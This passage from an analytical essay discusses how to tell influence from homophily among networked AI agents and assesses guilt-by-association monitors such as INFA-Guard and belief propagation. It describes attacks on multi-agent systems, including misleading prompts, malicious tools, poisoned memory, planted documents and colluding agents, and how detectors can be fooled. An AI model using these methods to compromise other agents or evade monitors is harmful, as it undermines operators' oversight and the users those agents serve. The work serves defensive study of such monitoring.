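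Liu (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Treatment Effects from Network Data*, develops this approach for treatments whose effects spill over to other people. The data come from 3,018 residents of 16 Ugandan villages, 135 of whom had adopted a service for texting local officials. Village leaders had nearly twice as many ties as other residents, and leadership plausibly affects political participation too. Most methods take the network as given, so they can estimate the effect of having two adopter friends only for people with at least two ties, who in these villages were older and more often leaders. Liu instead models how ties form and averages over the networks that could have arisen. This extends the estimate to people with few ties, using similar people who happened to have more.

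Liu's method requires a stronger assumption, that the recorded characteristics account for the ties. A company that wrote its own routing rule is in an unusually good position to meet this assumption, because it can calculate the probability of each link instead of guessing. But the method estimates the total effect of a treatment, such as giving some agents a new tool, and does not isolate the part caused by one agent's behaviour influencing another's.

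### Inferring hidden traits from the graph

If similar agents link to each other, the pattern of links should show which agents are similar. Shalizi and McFowland prove a theorem based on this idea. They assume that each member of the network has a hidden location that sets its chances of linking with every other member. The analyst estimates these locations from the whole network and adds them to the regression as controls.

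They prove that this works for two kinds of network. In a *block model*, each member belongs to one of a fixed number of communities, and the chance of a link between two members depends only on their communities. With enough members, the analyst can assign everyone correctly, and the bias in the estimate of influence shrinks exponentially as the network grows. In a *latent space model*, each member is a point in a continuous space, and closer points link more often. The bias shrinks there too, but more slowly.

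Shalizi and McFowland had to assume that the network follows one of these models exactly and that the analyst knows which one, along with the number of communities or the geometry of the space. They also had to assume that any lasting trait that affects behaviour is either fully captured by the location or independent of it, and that the effects add up without interacting. Even then, the guarantee is for very large networks, and a strong enough hidden trait can produce a large bias at any given size.

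AI agents fit these conditions poorly. An agent's base model is one of a short list, but the agent may also have traits that vary by degree, such as how readily it takes risks. Shalizi and McFowland say there is no known way to recover all of a hidden trait that is partly discrete and partly continuous. Their block-model result also assumes that the chance of a link between any two members stays constant as the network grows, so everyone accumulates many links. But the median agent on Moltbook replied to one other agent, which leaves an estimator with very little data.

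Starck (2026), in *Improving control over unobservables with network data*, deals with sparse networks by assuming that people become choosier as the pool of possible partners grows. A person's friends then match them more and more closely on hidden traits, and can serve as a comparison group. An operator could use this to check whether a software update makes agents leak, by comparing updated agents with neighbours not yet updated. But the method estimates the effect of an agent's own treatment, here the update, and in its basic form assumes that agents do not affect each other. It also needs links between similar agents. Many agent links join complementary ones, as when an HR agent hands a task to a finance agent, and such neighbours make a poor comparison group.

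### Placebo behaviours and outside shocks

Acne, height and headaches don't spread between friends, but all three appeared to when Cohen-Cole and Fletcher applied common methods for detecting peer effects to a survey of American adolescents in 2008. Researchers call an outcome that friends cannot influence a *negative control*. If a method finds influence on such an outcome, something else explains why the friends are alike.

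A single negative control gives a warning. Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Causal Peer Effects Using Double Negative Controls*, use a pair of them to correct the estimate. One is a placebo outcome for the student, such as the student's own headaches, which the friend's behaviour cannot affect. The other is a placebo exposure, such as the friend's headaches, which cannot affect the student. Both must be related to the hidden trait. In the simplest linear case the correction is:

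influence = raw gap − placebo gap × scaling ratio

Suppose agents whose neighbour misbehaved last week are 12 points more likely to misbehave this week. The same agents also score 4 points higher on the placebo outcome, which must be due to hidden similarity. To convert that 4-point gap to the misconduct scale, the analyst compares how strongly the neighbour's placebo outcome predicts the agent's misconduct with how strongly it predicts the agent's placebo outcome. If the first association is twice the second, similarity accounts for 4 × 2 = 8 of the 12 points and influence for the other 4. The difference-in-differences method uses past behaviour as the placebo and assumes the two associations are equal, which would attribute 12 − 4 = 8 points to influence.

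For AI agents, a possible placebo outcome is the rate of formatting errors in an agent's calls to its own tools, which no other agent sees. This rate probably differs between base models, so it could help if the hidden trait is the base model. It wouldn't help if the hidden trait is an owner's secret instruction to several agents to run a scam, because that instruction doesn't affect formatting. If the hidden trait has several categories, the placebo outcome also needs at least that many, and an operator that has never seen the trait can't easily check whether it has enough.

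An *instrumental variable* is an outside shock that changes a neighbour's behaviour and affects the agent only through that change. For example, a vendor might send a patch to randomly chosen agents. If misconduct falls by 20 percentage points among the patched agents and by 4 among their unpatched neighbours, dividing 4 by 20 suggests that a neighbour's misconduct raises an agent's own chance of misconduct by 20 percentage points.

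Luo, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Identification and estimation of causal peer effects using instrumental variables*, work out the conditions for pairs, with one instrument for each member, and apply the method to the effect of retirement on couples' cognition. In terms of the patch, the conditions are:

- Who gets the patch is unrelated to hidden traits.
- The patch changes the misconduct of the agent that receives it, and has no direct effect on its partner's.
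- The patch affects the partner's later behaviour only through that change in misconduct.
- No hidden trait alters both how well the patch works and how strongly misconduct spreads.

Randomising the patch secures only the first of these. Without randomisation, even the first may not hold, and Egami and Tchetgen Tchetgen doubt that it does for many published instruments. If careful owners install patches early and their agents deal mostly with each other, having the patch is another sign of the hidden trait. An outage at a model provider can also fail as a shock, because linked agents often use the same provider and go down together.

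### Settling for a lower bound

A monitor may only need to know whether there is any influence, not how strong it is. In *Statistical Tests for Contagion in Observational Social Network Studies*, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2012) present tests for the presence of influence that allow for any number of hidden traits, however those traits relate to links.

A simple example follows linked pairs, Alice and Bob, over four days. It assumes that there is no influence and that each person's habits are fixed, so the chance of acting today depends only on hidden traits and on what that person did yesterday. For Bob, the sequence "no, no, yes, no" is then as likely as "no, yes, no, no", because both contain the same changes in a different order. Therefore, among pairs in which each person acted on exactly one of the two middle days and at least one person did the same thing on day four as on day one, Alice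 and Bob should have acted on the same middle day as often as on different ones. If Bob copies Alice a day late, there will be too many pairs in which Alice acted on day two and Bob on day three. In a simple model where Bob copies with probability 0.4 and otherwise acts at random, the imbalance is 7.5% of all pairs.

The test is weak when misconduct is rare, because a pair counts only if both members misbehave during the middle days. In the running example of 1,000 agents and 5,000 links, ten misbehaving agents can form at most 45 pairs.

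The assumption of fixed habits is also hard to defend when agents accumulate memories or their owners edit their prompts. On Chirper.ai, posts moved steadily away from the agents' backstories. An owner who schedules A for Monday and B for Tuesday breaks the assumption, and the test would wrongly count the schedule's effect as influence.

*Sensitivity Bounds and Conservative Inference for Contagion under Latent Homophily* (2026) needs only two observations of each agent, the minimum for detecting contagion. It applies when behaviour is yes-or-no and the hidden type is categorical. The type must stay fixed between the two observations, and behaviour must not alter the links once they form. An agent that drops a trading partner after being cheated violates the second condition.

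Shalizi and Thomas suggest another test that avoids the collider by ignoring the links. The analyst randomly splits all agents into two halves, predicts one half's behaviour from the other half's past while controlling for the first half's own past, and repeats this over many splits. Under their assumptions, any average predictive power must come from influence. They present the test as a demonstration of what is possible and warn that its statistical power may be very low. It would also wrongly indicate influence if every agent read the same poisoned document at a slightly different time.

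### Company systems and open markets

A company that runs all its own agents can often avoid this problem. In a fixed pipeline, the agents' hidden traits played no part in creating the links, so the first premise of Shalizi and Thomas's argument fails. Shared documents and tools can still make agents behave alike, but the company can log which agents used them.

If an orchestrator chooses helpers during a task, the company has to log what it read before each choice. A written routing policy is not enough if a language model applies it with some discretion. Suppose the orchestrator sends awkward customers to two agents, and awkward customers provoke rule-breaking. The link and the misconduct then share a cause that is not in the policy. If the orchestrator also considers past performance, an agent's behaviour affects its later links, so the log needs those performance records too.

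Companies also have an advantage over researchers on human networks, who could never list everything that shaped a person's behaviour. Whatever reaches a language model arrives as input that the surrounding software can save. If a company keeps the model version, the prompt, the memory and every message, very little of X has to stay hidden. But after a month of work no two agents have the same memory, so the analyst must still decide which differences matter. And if every agent in a team has the same prompt and permissions, the company may face Manski's problem again, because even complete logs would contain no variation in these to learn from.

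Message text helps only partly. An instruction hidden in A's message to B shows how A could have influenced B, but not that B would have behaved well without the message.

An outside monitor in an open market has few of these advantages and no record of what drives the links or the behaviour. It can still use placebos and bounds, but they have the weaknesses described above. A claim that misconduct is spreading through the market therefore deserves a good deal of doubt unless someone has randomised the links or the messages.

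The company that runs the platform is better placed than outsiders to separate homophily from influence. Moltbook's database listed the agents' owners, so the company could have compared linked agents with unlinked agents of the same owner. That would remove similarity due to common ownership, but not similarity between agents whose separate owners had written nearly the same private prompt.

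## What a misbehaving neighbour is evidence of

If misbehaving agents tend to be linked to each other, a monitor that has caught one should be more likely to find others among its neighbours than elsewhere in the network, even if nobody knows why they are linked. Zhou and colleagues make the most developed case for using this pattern. They built their defence system, INFA-Guard, partly on the "guilt-by-association principle" and prove a short theorem in support of it.

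### The theorem and its proof

Call an agent malicious if it was an attacker from the outset or became infected later. The theorem has two parts:

1. Every infected agent has at least one malicious neighbour, and a chain of infected agents leads from it back to an attacker.
2. An agent with a malicious neighbour is at least as likely to be infected as an agent picked at random.

Let *A* mean that an agent is infected and *B* that it has at least one malicious neighbour. The second part is then P(*A* | *B*) ≥ P(*A*).

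The proof of the first part is by contradiction. If all of an infected agent's neighbours were benign, none of them could have infected it, so at least one must be malicious. If that neighbour is an attacker, the chain is complete. If it is infected, the same argument applies to it, and so on until the chain reaches an attacker. As written, the proof has a small gap, because two infected agents could each serve as the other's malicious neighbour and the chain could loop forever. To fix this, each step should go to the neighbour that infected the current agent. That neighbour was malicious first, so the chain always moves back in time and cannot loop.

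The second part splits the probability of infection into two cases:

P(*A*) = P(*A* | *B*) P(*B*) + P(*A* | not *B*) P(not *B*)

The first part implies that an agent without a malicious neighbour is never infected, so the last term is zero and P(*A*) = P(*A* | *B*) P(*B*). Since P(*B*) is at most 1, P(*A* | *B*) is at least P(*A*).

By the same equation, a malicious neighbour multiplies the chance of infection by 1/P(*B*). If a tenth of all agents have a malicious neighbour, the chance goes up tenfold. If everyone in a group talks to everyone else and two members are attackers, every agent has a malicious neighbour, so P(*B*) is 1 and having such a neighbour is no evidence of infection.

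The theorem covers only infected agents. An attacker need not have a malicious neighbour, so the theorem doesn't imply that attackers are likely to be linked to each other.

### How INFA-Guard uses neighbours

INFA-Guard's detector is a graph neural network, a model that scores each agent partly from its neighbours' data. It estimates each agent's probability of being an attacker and its probability of being infected. INFA-Guard uses association first in training and then in correcting the labels.

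In training, Zhou and colleagues add a penalty for an infected agent with no plausible source nearby:

penalty = *p* × (1 − *a*)² × (1 − *i*)²

Here *p* is the agent's own infection probability, and *a* and *i* are the highest attacker and infection probabilities among its neighbours. For an agent with *p* = 0.8, *a* = 0.1 and *i* = 0.2, the penalty is 0.41. If one neighbour's attacker probability is 0.9 instead, the penalty falls to 0.005. The model can therefore reduce the penalty by lowering the agent's infection probability or by raising a neighbour's attacker or infection probability. A separate part of the loss penalises predictions that depart from the true labels in the training data, which should limit the second option.

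Once the detector is running there are no true labels, and a set of rules adjusts its output:

- If an agent labelled infected has a neighbour that the detector also labelled infected or an attacker, the label stays.
- If it has no such neighbour, is more than two steps from any labelled attacker, and its infection probability is not rising noticeably, the system drops the label as a false positive.
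- If it has no such neighbour but fails either of the other two conditions, the label stays and the system also labels its most suspicious neighbour.
- If an agent labelled benign shows a clear rise in infection probability, the system labels that agent's most suspicious neighbour too.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on groups of agents that exchanged answers for three rounds. The table gives the percentage of agents whose final response was wrong or harmful when they ran on GPT-4o-mini and the links were random.

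| Attack | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading prompts, commonsense questions | 59.3 | 31.7 | 23.3 |
| Misleading prompts, academic questions | 41.0 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| Misleading prompts, school mathematics | 18.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Malicious tools | 67.5 | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3 | 18.0 | 6.1 |

INFA-Guard was the best or joint best of seven defences in all five tests. But with agents built on a larger model, Qwen3-235B, it came second on malicious tools, with a failure rate of 3.7% against 0.3% for AgentSafe, which controls agents' access to data. INFA-Guard also worked without retraining in groups of 20 and 50 agents, where the failure rate after three rounds was about 9%, compared with 21% and 17% without a defence.

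These are good results for a defence, but they're weaker evidence that having a misbehaving neighbour makes an agent suspect. Zhou and colleagues removed the system's parts one at a time, including the neighbour penalty and the correction rules, and performance fell each time. It fell most when they removed the repair step, in which the system replaces attackers and rewrites infected agents' replies. Zhou and colleagues report no false positive rate and no runs without an attack, so we don't know how many honest agents the system replaced.

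Wrongly replacing an agent also does little harm in these tests, because all the agents are answering the same question. The system overwrites a suspected attacker with a copy of a benign agent, including its model, role, memory and tools. In a company, that could turn the finance agent into a second HR agent.

### Infection without an infected neighbour

The proof works only if every infection arrives over an edge the monitor can see, but the definition of an infected agent doesn't mention edges. In the question-answering tests, an honest agent counts as infected if its answer is right at the start and wrong later, whatever caused the change.

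Language models often change their answers when asked to reconsider, even if they learn nothing about other models' answers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 multiple-choice questions separately. They then asked each copy to answer the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed again, under different conditions. When a copy reconsidered its answer without learning anything about the others, it changed its answer in 37% of cases.

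In 452 of those cases the answer went from right to wrong, which is nearly a quarter of the answers that had been right. Under INFA-Guard's definition, these agents would count as infected, although they had received no messages. In the other conditions, the copies saw their peers' answers, with or without the reasoning. Among the agents that had kept their answers when reconsidering alone, 461 went from a right answer to a peer's wrong one, so on these questions agents went wrong by themselves about as often as peers misled them.

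These were disputed questions, so unstable answers are to be expected. The wording of the request also matters. On another benchmark, a neutral request to answer again changed 9% of answers, while an explicit request to reconsider changed 17%. The rate without an attack could be much lower on easy questions. The premise is also safer for tool attacks, since an agent is unlikely to make, by chance, the exact tool call an attacker wants.

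A planted document can turn several agents at once. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, or *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) in full citation, describes

 a debate among three models that had all read evidence containing one misleading planted sentence. The debates started with as many right team decisions as wrong ones. Discussion turned right decisions wrong five times as often as it repaired wrong ones, and the error rate rose from 50% to 59.5%. A plausible explanation is that the agents' agreement reflected the sentence they had all read and added no independent evidence. A monitor looking only at the edges would see wrong answers spreading between neighbours and could miss the document.

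Even when one agent does cause another to misbehave, there may be no edge between them, as when the first puts a false entry in a shared ledger that the second reads. *MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), co-written by INFA-Guard's first author, states that influence through memory need not follow the communication edges. An operator can add edges to represent shared memory, but if many agents use the same store, P(*B*) moves towards 1 and the evidence loses its value.

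Despite these exceptions, the inequality holds as long as infection is at least as common among agents with a malicious neighbour as among those without one, but the effect can be much smaller. Suppose half of all agents have a malicious neighbour. If every infection comes from a neighbour, agents with a malicious neighbour have twice the average risk. If instead 20% of agents go wrong anyway and a malicious neighbour adds 3 percentage points, their risk is 23%, against an average of 21.5%, so the evidence is almost useless.

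The three-point figure is invented but not extreme. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put three colluding agents into debates of five, so every honest agent faced a malicious majority. Only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with a right answer switched to a wrong one. Flagging all of these agents because they debated with malicious ones would have been wrong about 97% of the time.

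Other agents are much more easily swayed by their peers. In *SLMJury* (2026), small models debated how to judge an answer, and when they disagreed, mistaken peers swayed the correct model in 35–40% of cases. The strength of a misbehaving neighbour as evidence therefore has to be measured on the system in question.

### Labels that confirm each other

The first correction rule keeps an infected label if a neighbour also has a suspicious label. Zhou and colleagues call such a neighbour "confirmed", but its label is only another prediction by the same detector. If the detector wrongly labels two linked honest agents, each label becomes the reason for keeping the other. In the theorem, timing rules out this circularity, but the correction rule has no such safeguard.

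A wrongly labelled agent can easily have a wrongly labelled contact by chance. Suppose a network has no attacker, each agent has ten contacts, and the detector wrongly labels 5% of agents as infected, independently of each other. The chance that a wrongly labelled agent has at least one wrongly labelled contact is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so the rule would keep about two in five of the false labels by chance alone. If the agents are copies of one model that make the same mistakes, the errors will cluster and the share could be higher.

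The last two rules can add errors. INFA-Guard tracks a running average of each agent's infection probability, with a weight of 0.3 on the newest score, and treats a rise of 0.05 in that average as significant. The newest score therefore has to exceed the old average by about 17 percentage points. An agent whose score rises from 10% to 27% may still count as benign, yet the rule labels its neighbour with the highest attacker probability as an attacker. The rule sets no minimum for that probability, so a neighbour at 4% could receive the label if all the others score lower.

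A more cautious rule would keep a label only if a chain of earlier events led back to an agent with evidence of its own, such as a message containing the attack. This rule is closer to what the theorem describes.

### A likelihood ratio of 7.5 and a precision of 7%

We need the base rate of misbehaviour and the pattern of links to work out how likely a flagged agent is to be guilty, because the theorem's inequality doesn't determine that probability.

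In the running example, 10 of 1,000 agents misbehave and each agent has ten contacts. Suppose one in ten contacts of a misbehaving agent also misbehaves, which is strong clustering, since random linking would give about one in a hundred. Suppose also that contacts are otherwise independent and, generously, that the monitor can identify all ten misbehaving agents when it looks for misbehaving contacts.

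Each of a guilty agent's ten contacts is honest with probability 0.9, so all ten contacts are honest with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The agent therefore has a 0.65 chance of having at least one bad contact, and on average about 6.5 of the ten guilty agents have one.

The ten guilty agents have 100 contacts in total, of which 90 are honest. The 990 honest agents have 9,900 contacts in total, and the same 90 links connect them to guilty agents. The probability that a given contact of an honest agent is guilty is therefore 90/9,900, or 0.91%. With ten contacts each, honest agents have a 1 − 0.9909¹⁰, or 8.7%, chance of having at least one guilty contact, which is about 86 honest agents.

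A monitor that flags everyone with a bad contact flags about 93 agents, and 6.5 of them are guilty. Its precision is 7%.

The *likelihood ratio* measures the strength of the evidence. It is the chance of seeing the evidence if the agent is guilty, divided by the chance of seeing it if the agent is honest, here 0.65/0.087, or about 7.5. Multiplying the odds of guilt before the evidence, 1 to 99, by 7.5 gives 7.5 to 99, which is again a probability of 7%. The evidence is fairly strong, but there are so many honest agents that most flagged agents are still honest. If half of all agents misbehaved, as in some attack experiments, the same ratio would give a precision of 88%.

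Stronger clustering doesn't help much if the number of links stays the same. Suppose the ten guilty agents form five linked pairs. Each then has exactly one guilty neighbour, so no agent misbehaves without a misbehaving neighbour, as the theorem requires. The monitor catches all ten, but it still flags about 86 honest agents, so its precision is only about 10%.

Requiring two bad contacts would help more. In the original version, about 2.6 guilty agents and 3.5 honest ones meet that standard, which gives a precision of 43%. But the monitor would miss about three quarters of the guilty agents.

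### Prediction without a causal story

A monitor can use an agent's misbehaving contacts to predict its misbehaviour without knowing the cause, just as an insurer can use a driver's age to predict accidents without knowing why young drivers crash more often. Hidden similarity between neighbours makes it impossible to identify influence from logs alone, but if anything it is one reason why a neighbour's behaviour is informative.

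For choosing whom to inspect, the reply seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, and

 it needs no theory of how the agents came to be alike. Reading the logs of 93 agents chosen at random would turn up about one culprit, while reading those of the 93 with a bad contact turns up six or seven. A monitor that has caught only one misbehaving agent can expect to find one more among its ten contacts, against a tenth of one among ten random agents.

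Blaming an agent requires knowing what it did. A misbehaving neighbour might be grounds for predicting that an agent leaked a password, but it doesn't show that the agent did so, or did so for any reason of its own. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses intervention to test which step caused a failure. It reruns a step under the same policy and measures how the distribution of outcomes changes. A correlation between neighbours can suggest which step to rerun, but it can't show that the step caused the failure.

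Quarantine is also an intervention, so whether it helps depends on the cause, as with the leaked password. At a precision of 7%, the monitor removes about 13 honest agents for every guilty one. Even if removing a guilty agent always stopped the harm, it would have to do more than 13 times as much good as removing an honest one does harm.

A predictive pattern may also fail in a new deployment, because it lasts only as long as whatever produces it. Suppose the rule from the running example is applied to a market where fraudulent agents look for honest victims and never deal with each other, so all 100 of their links go to honest agents. The same rule would flag about 96 honest agents and no fraudulent ones.

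The pattern might also not hold for a different model. Hao and colleagues repeated the test in which models reconsider their answers alone, using other models on the same benchmark. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. A detector that had learned on DeepSeek-V4-Flash to treat a changed answer as a sign of infection would raise many false alarms on Qwen3-Plus. INFA-Guard's success in larger groups is some evidence that a detector can transfer, but those groups faced the kinds of attack it was designed for, so the result doesn't show that the pattern would hold where agents form links for other reasons.

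### The gatecrashers at the rodeo

If a bad contact made it very likely that an agent was misbehaving, would that be enough to hold the agent responsible? Legal philosophers have argued about a similar question for decades, using an example from Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). Of the 1,000 people in the seats at a rodeo, only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a particular spectator, A, paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that A did not pay is 0.501.

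A civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not, so the organisers should win. Cohen finds this manifestly unjust. The same argument would work against every spectator, and the organisers could collect 1,000 admission fees while admitting that 499 people had already paid. Cohen concludes that legal proof can't rest on mathematical probability alone. The organisers' case seems to lack **individualised evidence**, meaning evidence of what this particular person did.

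That definition is still vague, because the figure of 0.501 is also about A in a sense. Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, makes it more precise by requiring a suitable causal connection between the evidence and the alleged act. In Thomson's main example, a cab forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night, and six in ten of the cabs in town belong to the Red Cab company. The market share has no causal connection with the accident. Three other kinds of evidence would have one:

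- A witness says that the cab looked red. The cab's being red would explain why it looked that way.
- Red Cab's drivers had a drunken party that evening. The party would explain why a red cab caused the accident.
- A red cab with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on. The driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Thomson argues that a jury relying on market share alone is merely lucky if its verdict is true, whereas a causal connection, if it exists, guarantees that the verdict is true. She doesn't claim that individualised evidence makes guilt more probable than market share does, since an eyewitness may be quite unreliable. Statistics can also be individualised evidence. For example, statistics on a company's workforce can be individualised evidence of racial discrimination, because an intention to discriminate would explain both the statistics and the refusal to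 hire a particular applicant.

All three kinds of evidence have counterparts in an agent's logs. Suppose agent B is suspected of leaking a password. A record of B's outgoing request is like the witness, a hidden instruction in B's inbox is like the party, and an earlier leak by B to the same address is like the second crash.

On Thomson's account, individualised evidence must be causally connected to the fact it supports, and a bad neighbour may or may not meet that test. If agent A turned B, A's misconduct helps to explain B's. If one owner's prompt drives both, the prompt is a common cause. If A only sent B a routine invoice, there is no such connection. The monitor can't tell these cases apart from the edge alone. It has to look at the message, the prompt or B's own conduct, and once it has done so, the edge adds little evidence.

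*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) offers a test that doesn't need a theory of causes. A belief is *sensitive* if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. The paper compares two people who believe that a lottery ticket has lost. One knows only the odds and would believe the same if the ticket had won. The other read the results in a newspaper and would probably not believe the ticket had lost if it had won, because the newspaper would probably have printed its number. The two beliefs can be equally likely to be true, but only the second is sensitive.

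In the gatecrasher example, John is one of 1,000 people at a stadium where only ten bought tickets. A court that convicts John on those numbers would have convicted him even if he had bought a ticket. Flagging agent B because its neighbour A misbehaved usually has the same problem. If B had been honest, A would still have misbehaved, the edge between them would still exist, and the monitor would still have flagged B. The exception is an edge that exists only because B took part in the scheme. By contrast, a monitor that flags B for its outgoing requests would most likely not have flagged B if B had sent none.

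### Do software agents deserve individualised evidence?

At a base rate of 1%, the puzzle about individualised evidence hardly arises, because the flag isn't accurate enough to make guilt probable. Thomson gives a similar case, in which a witness saw a one-legged, left-handed, bald and very tall man commit a killing. Only one man in ten million fits that description, but with a billion men in the world, 100 would fit, so a suspect who matches is only 1% likely to be guilty. The puzzle begins when association does make guilt probable, as it might in a small group where most agents have already turned out to be part of a scam.

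Even then, it isn't obvious why anyone should insist on sensitivity. Enoch and colleagues ask readers to choose between two criminal justice systems for their children. One convicts only on evidence that can support knowledge, while the other is less strict about this but convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and consider preferring the first a kind of fetishism. Enoch and Spectre return to these doubts in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* (2019), replying to a critic who prefers a related condition called safety.

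For Enoch and colleagues, the reason to be cautious about convicting on statistics is incentives. If the court will convict John on statistics whether or not he buys a ticket, he has no reason to buy one. Statistics can still justify other decisions, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record. Enoch and colleagues also leave open that blame may require knowledge.

For a company's own agents, only accuracy and the harm caused or prevented seem to matter. A company that wrongly isolates its HR agent mostly harms itself, and it can weigh that loss against the harm it expected to prevent. It doesn't owe the agent a hearing unless such agents have interests of their own, which is a separate question.

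In an open market, suspending an agent harms other people. A trader whose selling agent is suspended loses income, and a traveller may lose a booking halfway through. They are in John's position, and the incentive argument applies to them directly. If a platform flags agents for their contacts, spending money to keep an agent honest does not protect its owner. The owner does gain a reason to avoid bad partners, but this can help only if the agent can choose its partners and recognise the bad ones. An agent that refused to collude would be flagged along with those that agreed.

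Thomson's account also suggests how much evidence to demand. The more the loss from acting on a false belief exceeds the loss from failing to act on a true one, the surer one has to be of a real connection. Reading an agent's logs by mistake does very little harm, so a bad contact is reason enough to read them. Banning its owner from a market by mistake may take away someone's livelihood, so the platform should have evidence of what that agent did. The decision is harder when an attack is spreading by the minute, because waiting also does serious harm. A platform might then reasonably hold an agent's payments for ten minutes because of a bad contact, provided it uses those minutes to read the messages.

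## How graph detectors score an agent by its neighbours

Graph detectors use an agent's neighbours in two opposite ways. **Propagation** raises an agent's suspicion score when its neighbours look suspicious, because bad agents may link to each other or infect the agents they talk to. **Contrast** raises the score when the agent differs from its neighbours, because most agents are presumably honest and behave alike. An infected agent in a cluster of infected agents therefore gets a high score from propagation and a low one from contrast. INFA-Guard's neighbour penalty is a form of propagation.

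### Propagation on a star

The simplest form of propagation is averaging. Each agent starts with a score between 0 and 1 based on its own conduct, and the monitor then updates all the scores at once:

new score = ½ × own score + ½ × mean of the neighbours' scores

Averaging an agent's own score with those of its neighbours can help when the evidence about the agent is weak. An agent that scores 0.3 on its own messages moves up to 0.6 if its neighbours average 0.9, and down to 0.2 if they average 0.1. *Networked Markets, Fragmented Data* (2025) uses propagation to find money launderers that its main detector scored too low. It averages the scores of each account's transactions, spreads these averages between linked accounts, and then gives each transaction the higher of its two accounts' scores. An honest customer's payment to a launderer therefore gets at least the launderer's score.

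Now put an attacker with a score of 0.9 at the centre of a star. Around it are honest agents with scores of 0.1, each linked only to the attacker. An orchestrator and its helpers have this shape. One update gives:

- attacker: ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5
- each honest agent: ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.5

Every agent now scores 0.5, and further updates won't change the scores. The monitor can only flag all the agents or none, whereas before the update, any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would have separated the attacker from the rest.

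Other rules give different results on the same star:

| Rule | Attacker | Each honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Half own score, half neighbours' mean | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Neighbours' mean only, one step | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Half original score, half neighbours' mean, repeated until stable | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Belief propagation, with ten honest agents | 0.26 | 0.09 |

The third row follows the update in *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2024), which spreads reputation scores by replacing each node's label with the average of its neighbours' labels. On the star, one step swaps the attacker's score with everyone else's.

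The method in the fourth row mixes each agent's original score back in at every step. The attacker still ranks highest, but the honest agents' scores rise from 0.10 to 0.37. Suppose a less obvious attacker, with a starting score of 0.3, is at the centre of another star of honest agents. Its score settles at 0.23, so every honest agent around the first attacker ranks above the second attacker.

### Belief propagation

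Belief propagation, which Pearl introduced in 1982, works with probabilities. The analyst sets a *coupling*, the probability that two linked agents have the same label, which is 0.6 in the table. A neighbour with a 10% chance of being bad contributes 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42 towards "bad" and 0.58 towards "honest", so it multiplies the agent's odds of being bad by 0.42/0.58, or 0.724.

One such neighbour makes little difference, but the attacker in the star has ten. Contact with these honest agents lowers its odds from 9 to 1 down to 9 × 0.724¹⁰, or about 0.36 to 1, which is a probability of 26%. The attacker still ranks highest, but a monitor that flags agents above 50% would miss it.

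The coupling can favour dissimilar neighbours instead. At 0.5 the links have no effect, and below 0.5 a bad neighbour makes an agent look more honest, which would suit a market where fraudsters seek out honest victims. *Linearized and Single-Pass Belief Propagation* (2014) also allows a mix of both patterns, such as one class whose members link to each other and two classes whose members link to the opposite class. This could describe fraudsters who deal through accomplices and avoid each other.

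Someone has to choose the coupling, though, and a wrong choice can make the detector inaccurate. According to *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of methods for social networks, the detector SybilBelief tends to give linked accounts the same label and fails where homophily is low. Its successor, SybilFrame, first collects evidence about individual accounts and links, then combines it across the graph.

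Another option is to learn a separate weight for each edge, as in *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification with Joint Weight Learning* (2018). This method also accounts for the direction of each edge. A fake Twitter account can follow anyone, so having a fake follower is no evidence against an account, but following a fake account is some evidence. Similarly, an agent that receives an attacker's message has done nothing yet, whereas one that contacts a known attacker has at least chosen to do so.

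Koutra and colleagues prove in *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches* that belief propagation, random walks with restarts and a form of semi-supervised learning all lead to a similar matrix-inversion problem. Roughly, each agent's final score is a weighted sum of all agents' starting scores, with weights that depend on the graph. Switching between these methods changes how far suspicion spreads, but an honest agent near an attacker still inherits some of it.

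### Message passing in a graph neural network

A graph neural network starts with a feature vector for each agent, a list of numbers that is usually an embedding of the text the agent wrote. In each layer, the network combines the agent's vector with a summary of its neighbours' vectors. This step is called message passing, although the "messages" are vectors and not the agents' own messages. After the last layer, a classifier turns each agent's vector into a score. With two layers, an agent's score depends on agents up to two links away.

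If the combination is a plain half-and-half average, every agent in the star ends up with the same vector. No classifier can then separate them, because their inputs are identical. Repeated averaging tends to make nodes indistinguishable, a problem known as *over-smoothing*. *Label Information Enhanced Fraud Detection against Low Homophily in Graphs* (2023) points out that fraudsters' evasive behaviour can link them to nodes unlike themselves, and that indiscriminate averaging then makes detectors worse.

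Learned weights can fix this if the network weights an agent's own features separately from its neighbours'. With a weight of +1 on an agent's own score and −1 on its neighbours' mean, the attacker in the star gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and each honest agent gets 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. These weights produce contrast, but a graph neural network can learn either contrast or propagation from its training data, or use one for some features and the other for the rest.

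If each edge's features include an embedding of the messages sent along it, the network can also learn to pass on suspicion only along edges where the text looks like an attack. If the attacker sends one agent a hidden instruction and the others routine invoices, only the first agent's score has to rise, though that agent may not have obeyed the instruction.

### Contrast and the honest dissenter

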